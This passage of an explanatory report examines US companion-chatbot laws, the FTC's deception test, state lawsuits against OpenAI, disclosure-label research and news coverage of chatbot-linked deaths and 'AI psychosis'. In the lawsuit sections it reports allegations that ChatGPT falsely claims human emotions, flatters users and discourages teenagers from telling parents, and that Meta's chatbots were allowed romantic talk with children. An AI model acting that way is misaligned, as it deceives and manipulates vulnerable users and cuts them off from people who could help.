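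California's reminders for minors also depend on what the company knows about the user's age. A court might have to decide whether a company "knows" a user's age when the user has only typed it into the chatbot. Typing it was not enough to switch on ChatGPT's teen mode in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests.

Some duties in these laws don't depend on what the user believes. Both states require companies to have procedures for responding to suicidal users. California also requires annual reports on the number of crisis referrals, without personal information, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. The earlier version of SB 243 would also have made companies take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals, which can keep people coming back. That provision, which was dropped, might have helped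 users who knew they were talking to software.

Injured users can sue in California, but only the attorney general can enforce New York's law. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* puts the maximum penalty at $15,000 a day, and the money goes to a suicide prevention fund.

### Do reminders work?

Some supporters of reminders think they can help even users who know they are talking to an AI. The New York lawmaker Alex Bores, quoted in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, said that these users still start to treat it like a human. Bores thinks a reminder interrupts them as they develop feelings for it. This is a better argument than saying users are confused, but it is harder to test because a study would have to measure the effect of repeated reminders over weeks or months.

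Disclosure can have a very large effect on people who would otherwise mistake a chatbot for a human. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo and colleagues studied a financial company's sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as well as skilled workers. When the chatbot disclosed at the start of the call that it was a machine, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers thought the disclosed chatbot knew less and had less empathy, although the software was the same.

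These customers had no reason to expect a machine, but someone who downloads Replika has every reason to. The experiment supports the rule that a company must not pass a chatbot off as a person. It doesn't show whether repeated reminders have any effect on someone who already understands that they are talking to a chatbot.

Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak reported in *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact* (2024) that replies written by an AI made people feel more heard than those written by humans, but that people felt less heard when they thought a reply came from an AI. So a label might weaken an attachment, as Bores hopes, but it might also take away some of the comfort that a lonely person was getting. The experiment doesn't show which effect would matter more over time.

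People who feel less understood by a chatbot may still defer to it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) had about 1,600 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policy. Some arguments were labeled as written by an AI and others as written by a human expert. Most participants believed the labels, but the labels made no significant difference to how much the arguments changed their minds.

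A label might even encourage some kinds of reliance. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, participants asked for verdicts more often when their partner was labelled as AI, though the label may not have been the reason. Telling people that a chatbot is not human gives them no reason to stop treating its answers as authoritative, and the notices in the table don't have to mention that it can be wrong.

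### The argument that reminders could hurt

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue against mandatory reminders in *Reminders That Chatbots Are Not Human Are Risky* (2026). They say that people who seek out a chatbot for conversation mostly know what it is, so they learn nothing from the reminder. Some confide in it because it is not human and won't judge them or gossip, and a reminder could encourage them to confide more.

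They also worry about isolated people. If a chatbot is the only thing that makes someone feel supported, a message that it is not a person may remind them that they have nobody. They want researchers to find out when such reminders help, and what to put in them, before lawmakers require them for everyone.

The first half of the argument fits what Vecchione's participants and the women who used Replika told interviewers. The second half, about harm, is less certain because Laestadius and Campos-Castillo did not test a reminder on isolated users, and a single sentence on a screen may be too easy to ignore to do much harm or good.

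There are reasons to keep at least some reminders. They are a small burden, and a few users are seriously mistaken about what chatbots are. Chatbots also sometimes claim to be human or sentient, and a notice from outside the conversation gives users something to weigh against those claims. An eight-year-old may still be unsure what a chatbot is, and a notice also informs a parent who is looking on.

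California combines two messages for minors, and it would probably help to separate them. "This is not human" corrects a belief that most users don't hold, while "Take a break" is meant to change behaviour and can work whatever the user believes. A company with a billion users could compare the two cheaply by randomly assigning users to see one, both or neither, and then tracking how much they used the chatbot and how lonely they felt.

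### The Federal Trade Commission's test for deception

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, can act against deceptive practices in almost any business, so it doesn't need a special definition of a companion chatbot. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who interpret it reasonably in the circumstances, and if it is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a particular person was harmed.

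If a company aims a practice at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. The statement mentions children, the elderly and the terminally ill. An adult might read an advertisement calling a chatbot "the friend who always cares" as ordinary exaggeration, but if the company aimed it at 12-year-olds, the FTC would judge it by how a reasonable 12-year-old would understand it.

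This standard protects vulnerable users more than California's test for notices does, but only if the company targeted them. Meta does not seem to have created Big sis Billie for people with dementia, so the FTC would probably judge the persona by its effect on a wider audience. Wongbandue's confusion would then count for less than if Meta had advertised in retirement homes.

The FTC can consider a practice deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers. The common belief that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database might therefore count against a company whose advertising encouraged it. The company would have a good defence if people had picked up the belief from search engines. Small print doesn't necessarily correct a misleading claim, so a tiny "AI" label may not offset a chatbot persona's claims to be real.

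In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into how AI chatbots affect children. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to report how they test companion chatbots for harm, how they make money from engagement and what they tell users and parents. In announcing the orders, the FTC explained that chatbots can imitate human emotions and behave like a friend, which may lead children and teenagers to trust them. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* treats the inquiry as a sign that federal enforcement may follow.

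The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, which it can use without suspecting a particular company of breaking the law, so the orders are not findings of wrongdoing. The companies' responses could include internal research on what young users believe, which outsiders have almost no other way to get.

### What the states say OpenAI led people to believe

State attorneys general enforce similar laws against deception, and they have moved faster. In December 2025 a bipartisan group of them wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others. They demanded more protection for users "who may not realize the dangers", according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025). The same presumption about users appears in the lawsuits that followed.

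Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding serious risks and deceiving people about the product's "true nature and dangers". Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued separately on 14 October. Texas followed on 23 October (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*), and Oregon on 17 November. California's suit that month concerned cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

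Most of these suits centre on the belief that ChatGPT is safe, allegedly often held by parents. Oregon is seeking $2.035 billion and accuses OpenAI of "lying to parents" about safety, in the words of the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026). Florida's complaint cites LinkedIn advertisements that assured parents ChatGPT had "always-on teen safety protections", according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. Bernard and Hendrix add that the October complaints describe even the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings as part of a false appearance of safety.

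An advertisement aimed at parents should be judged by what a reasonable parent would understand it to mean. OpenAI can reply that its statement is true because the protections exist. The states would have to show that parents understood the statement as a promise that the protections work reliably. The teen mode missed crisis referrals in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, which might help the states, but those tests came after the statements cited in Florida's complaint.

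Other allegations correspond to the beliefs that a chatbot is an oracle or a friend. In its petition, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026), Texas accuses OpenAI of promoting a product that "functions unreliably while falsely representing that reliability". Texas also alleges that ChatGPT "falsely represents itself as having human emotions and characteristics" to earn users' trust. Florida describes "a tool that feigns human compassion" in its complaint, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, used the phrase "fake friend" in a statement reproduced in Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

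The friend allegation may be harder to prove than the others. OpenAI does not tell customers that ChatGPT has feelings, so the states must rely on what the chatbot writes and how it is designed to sound. A sympathetic phrase such as "that sounds awful" isn't clearly a claim about anything. Arizona makes a more concrete allegation, that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, authorities or friends (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). If the chat logs confirm this, a court could find the practice harmful without deciding whether any teenager believed the chatbot cared.

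Families like the Raines, whose son died, have to show that ChatGPT caused the death, but a state bringing a deception claim generally has to show only that OpenAI's statements or practices were likely to mislead people about something important. To collect large damages, though, the state may need evidence of actual losses.

OpenAI says that it has built protections for young users that many other AI products lack, and that "no system can be perfect". It points to parental controls, break reminders and the teen mode it introduced in August 2026. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". According to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*, OpenAI also says that in February 2026 it retired GPT-4o, the model involved in many of the incidents in Florida's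 complaint. The retirement could weaken the case for ordering changes to the current product, but it doesn't address a claim about what OpenAI told people while GPT-4o was in use.

The attorneys general are advocates, and most of them are elected politicians. Seven of the eight who sued in October are Republicans. Klibanoff notes that OpenAI competes with Elon Musk, who was helping to finance the Texas attorney general's campaign for the US Senate. The states had also just seen Meta agree to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. Their allegations may still be true, but their press releases are a poor guide to how often ChatGPT harms people.

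If the states win, the remedy will matter as much as the verdict, because a company can correct a deceptive claim by withdrawing it. OpenAI could in principle stop describing ChatGPT as safe for teenagers and leave the chatbot unchanged. OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reports that Oregon is also seeking stronger safeguards.

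## How the press describes chatbot harms

Few people read legal complaints or chat logs, so jurors, lawmakers and other users probably learn about most chatbot harms from the news. Journalists have to say briefly who did what, which is difficult when one of the parties is software.

### Who acts in a headline

When the former pastor Scott Winters sued OpenAI, CBS News used the headline "ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims". An editor could have written at least two others from the same complaint:

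| Who acts | Headline | Question a reader might ask |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot | "ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man" (real, shortened) | Why did it give that advice? |
| The company | "OpenAI released chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice, lawsuit claims" (invented) | Why didn't OpenAI test it better? |
| The user | "Florida man turned to ChatGPT about his symptoms before nearly dying" (invented) | Why didn't he see a doctor? |

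Headlines often present both the software and the company as responsible for a harm. *Meta's Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) links to another Futurism story headlined "ChatGPT Killed a Man After OpenAI Brought Back 'Inherently Dangerous' GPT-4o, Lawsuit Claims". In this headline, ChatGPT does the killing, but OpenAI made the decision that led to it.

In the CBS News headline *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, from June 2026, the user is the one who acts. In the page's short description, the woman's mother instead alleges that the chatbot's design led to the death. Someone who saw only the headline would not learn that the product was allegedly at fault. Still, readers do not always blame the person who acts in a sentence. "Confided" is a sympathetic word, and many readers would think worse of ChatGPT because of it.

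### Human-like language in AI news

Critics have long complained that journalists write about AI as if it acted on its own. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) tried to measure this by scoring 1,682 headlines from ten European and American newspapers on an "AI anxiety index", based on how far each headline presented AI as autonomous, opaque and independent of humans.

More recent counts suggest that journalists seldom describe AI as having a mind. Digital Journal reports that researchers counted how often verbs such as "learns" and "knows" appeared with "AI" or "ChatGPT" in more than 20 billion words of English-language news from 20 countries. The most common pairing with "AI" was "needs", which appeared only 661 times. Even "needs" may not imply a mind, since "AI needs electricity" can be meant in the same way as "a car needs petrol".

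Counting mental verbs misses other ways of presenting software as the actor. According to *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, a scholar's notes on a 2026 study, 45.5% of news articles centred on language models presented the technology as an agent, but only 8.8% did so in explicitly mental terms. "ChatGPT encouraged him" would probably count towards the first figure, and "ChatGPT wanted him to stay" towards both. These studies cover AI news in general, much of it about business, so they offer little evidence of how reporters describe a death.

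### Coverage of deaths and psychiatric crises

Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, studied news reports of people who died or became seriously unwell after using a chatbot. They searched Google News in English and French and kept 71 articles about 36 cases, published between September 2025 and January 2026. Two people coded each article independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

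Of the 71 headlines, 29 were classed as alarmist, meaning their wording emphasised danger or catastrophe, 8 as moral panic and 16 as neutral. Of the 61 articles with a coded cause, 45 mainly attributed the harm to the AI system's behaviour and 8 to the company or its design choices. Two pointed to a failure by regulators or platforms, 6 were mixed or unclear, and none mainly blamed the user.

The articles also described the chatbot more often as a companion or friend (39 articles) or as a romantic or sexual partner (12) than as an authority or guide (4). Readers would therefore learn far more about the dangers of treating a chatbot as a friend than about the dangers of treating it as an authority, although the experiments described earlier give no reason to think that treating it as an authority is so much rarer.

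The figures describe news coverage, not chatbot users. The researchers searched for phrases such as "ChatGPT suicide" and "AI chatbot mental breakdown", which would favour severe cases and dramatic articles. A case that several outlets covered was counted several times.

### What suicide-reporting guidelines ask for

News reports about suicide can lead to more suicides. The World Health Organization's *Preventing suicide* (2023) is a guide for journalists on reducing this risk. According to the guide, which draws on more than 100 studies, the risk is greatest when coverage is repeated and prominent and when readers see themselves in the person who died. Stories about people who got through a crisis seem to have the opposite effect.

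WHO asks journalists to say where to get help, to leave out the method and location, to keep the word "suicide" out of headlines, and not to publish final messages. It also advises against explaining a death by a single factor, because a vulnerable reader with the same problem may identify with the person who died. In *Media Guidelines for Reporting Suicide* (2026), the British helpline charity Samaritans similarly warns against speculating about a "trigger", even when a witness at an inquest has suggested one.

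Coverage of chatbot cases often falls short of this. Only 18 of the 71 articles that Chung and colleagues studied included crisis resources, though not all 71 were about suicide. The June 2026 CBS headline contains the word "suicide".

The advice about final messages is harder to follow in these cases. Someone's last conversation with a chatbot may be much like a suicide note, and publishing it carries similar risks. But it is also the main evidence of what the product did, and 34 of 61 articles relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots. A reporter could limit the risks while keeping some of the evidence by describing the user's messages in general terms and quoting only the chatbot's replies, as long as those replies contain nothing dangerous, but readers still couldn't judge what the chatbot was responding to.

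### Does coverage give one cause and make users look ill?

Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* accuses the media of using sensational headlines, treating users as ill and reducing suicide to one explanation. Its main example is an episode of John Oliver's comedy programme *Last Week Tonight*. The article objects that coverage dwells on the chatbot and neglects both the warning signs people showed before they used one and why nobody noticed those signs.

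The first part of the criticism has good support. Only 4 of the 71 articles explicitly mentioned another explanation for the harm, such as an existing illness or trouble at home, while 57 did not. Reporters were more careful in how they described the chatbot's role. Of 61 articles, 33 described the link as "alleged" and 14 wrote that the chatbot "contributed to" the harm, while only 5 wrote that it "caused" it. But an article that calls a claim alleged and mentions no other possible cause still gives the reader only one explanation. This may be partly because many of the stories were about lawsuits, and a legal complaint presents one side's case.

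The evidence that coverage makes users look ill is weaker. In 38 of the 71 articles, the person's mental health history was unknown or missing. Twelve reported a history of mental illness, 4 implied one and 8 denied one. So in this sample, journalists left out mental health history more often than they reported illness. Leaving it out protects the person's privacy and dignity but makes the chatbot look more like the only cause. Journalists who try to fix one of the problems Techdirt describes may therefore make the other worse.

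Techdirt quotes a Reddit user who felt that Oliver had made users of the companion app Nomi "look like kooks". This is one viewer's reaction to one programme. Chung and colleagues did not report how often articles ridiculed users, so we can't tell from their study whether the complaint is justified.

### The label "AI psychosis"

In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis. The label "AI psychosis" became common in the press in mid-2025, as reports appeared of people who believed a chatbot was conscious or had revealed a conspiracy to them. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes that "AI psychosis" is not a recognised diagnosis and that what is known about the problem still comes largely from cases reported in the media.

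Specialists soon objected to the word "psychosis" because it also covers symptoms such as hallucinations and disordered thought, and most of the reported cases involved only delusions. In September 2025 James MacCabe, a professor of psychosis studies at King's College London, called it "a misnomer" in a *Wired* article and suggested "AI delusional disorder" instead (quoted in the mailing-list post *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*). The clinical psychologist Derrick Hull, who was helping to build a therapy chatbot, preferred "AI delusions", according to Futurism. Moore and colleagues chose the same term in their study of chat logs because it names a symptom rather than a diagnosis.

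Another objection is that the problem is not new, since technology featured in delusions long before chatbots. Carlbring and Andersson (2025) make this objection in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, but they see one important difference in that chatbots, unlike books and films, reply to the user.

In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, the philosophers Nielsen and Osler (2026) add that the label "AI psychosis" groups together cases that may need different treatment. People have applied it to the deaths of Sewell Setzer, the 14-year-old in the Garcia lawsuit, and Adam Raine, although the lawsuits centre on emotional dependence and suicidal thoughts, not on a loss of contact with reality. The term "AI-induced psychosis" is worse in one respect, because it presumes a cause. Nielsen and Osler compare it to diagnosing someone with "job loss psychosis". They also worry that people attached to a chatbot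 will hide the attachment if they expect others to call them psychotic.

Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) offers more precise terms for the chatbot's role. A chatbot may be a catalyst that triggers psychosis in someone with no history of it, or an amplifier of an existing illness. It may be a co-author that helps develop a risky plan, or the object of the delusion, as when someone believes it is sentient. Only the catalyst case would be AI psychosis in the strictest sense, and it is very hard to establish from press reports.

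By October 2026 researchers had begun to look for cases in medical records. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, researchers searched the records of 215,712 people receiving mental health care and classed 28 as having AI psychosis, about 13 in every 100,000. Another 28 had psychotic symptoms that featured AI, but the researchers did not class them as having AI psychosis. The true number could be higher, because a doctor who never asks about chatbots will not record their use. It could also be lower if some of the first 28 would have become ill anyway.

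Nielsen and Osler still see a case for keeping the label. It is memorable, directs attention to the companies, and may put pressure on them where regulation is weak. They think public anger about flattering chatbots led OpenAI to make GPT-5 less agreeable, though the company made it friendlier again within weeks, after users complained that it was cold.

### Reporting that led to official action

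Journalists have also uncovered information that users and their families had no way of finding. On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported that an internal Meta document had allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. The next day, Senator Josh Hawley cited the reporting when he announced an investigation and demanded records from Meta. Alongside its report on the document, Reuters had published an account of the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, who had set out to meet a Meta chatbot persona.

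More official action followed in September 2025. *DelusionEval* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to delusions, lists a Senate hearing that month called "Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots", and the Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into companion chatbots, including Meta's. The reporting was probably not the only reason for these steps, since the Raines had sued OpenAI in late August. The link to the reporting is clearest for Hawley's investigation, which he opened within a day of the reports and said was a response to them.

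The story about Meta's rules for its chatbot is strong evidence that press coverage can be useful even if much of it is alarmist. No user could have learned about those rules by talking to the chatbot. The story was also mainly about a company's decisions, unlike most of the articles that Chung and colleagues analysed.

### From coverage to belief

*Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings*, an opinion piece, argues that when trusted news sources describe chatbots as having thoughts and feelings, they deepen the confusion of people who already find it hard to keep a chatbot at a distance. If so, coverage could contribute to the harms it reports. For example, a reader who comes to believe that chatbots have minds might confide in one and be hurt, and an article about that harm might mislead other readers by describing what the chatbot "wanted".

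Coverage could affect jurors too. Someone who has read many articles that describe a chatbot as causing harm may blame the chatbot first, and some of that blame could then pass to the victim or the user, as it did in the mock-jury experiment. Articles that focus on a company's decisions might make this less likely.

The best test of whether wording matters is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned American adults to read seven or eight pages of explanatory articles about language models or recommendation systems. Some participants read articles with human-like wording, such as how models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read about "the mechanisms behind them". Another group read warnings of catastrophe. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility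 for various harms. The analysis included 815 people.

Human-like wording had little or no effect on these rankings across both technologies combined. The researchers used Bayes factors, a statistical measure that can give evidence that an effect is absent, so the result is stronger than a failure to detect one. For language models alone, the evidence favored no effect on the developer's ranking but was inconclusive for the user's and the AI's.

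The articles' content mattered more than how human-like their wording was. People who read the warnings saw AI's effect on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing. But even they did not noticeably change how much responsibility they assigned to the user or the developer. In the video experiments by Chen and colleagues, messages also changed some views but not others.

Researchers have measured what some of the coverage contains and how one reading session immediately affects readers, but these studies do not connect the two. Hou and colleagues used neutral explanatory articles, not reports of a death, and one of their example harms was a chatbot giving the wrong opening hours for a restaurant. They also caution that small effects could build up over years of reading. Neither they nor Chung and colleagues tracked whether readers later used chatbots differently or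 reached a different verdict.
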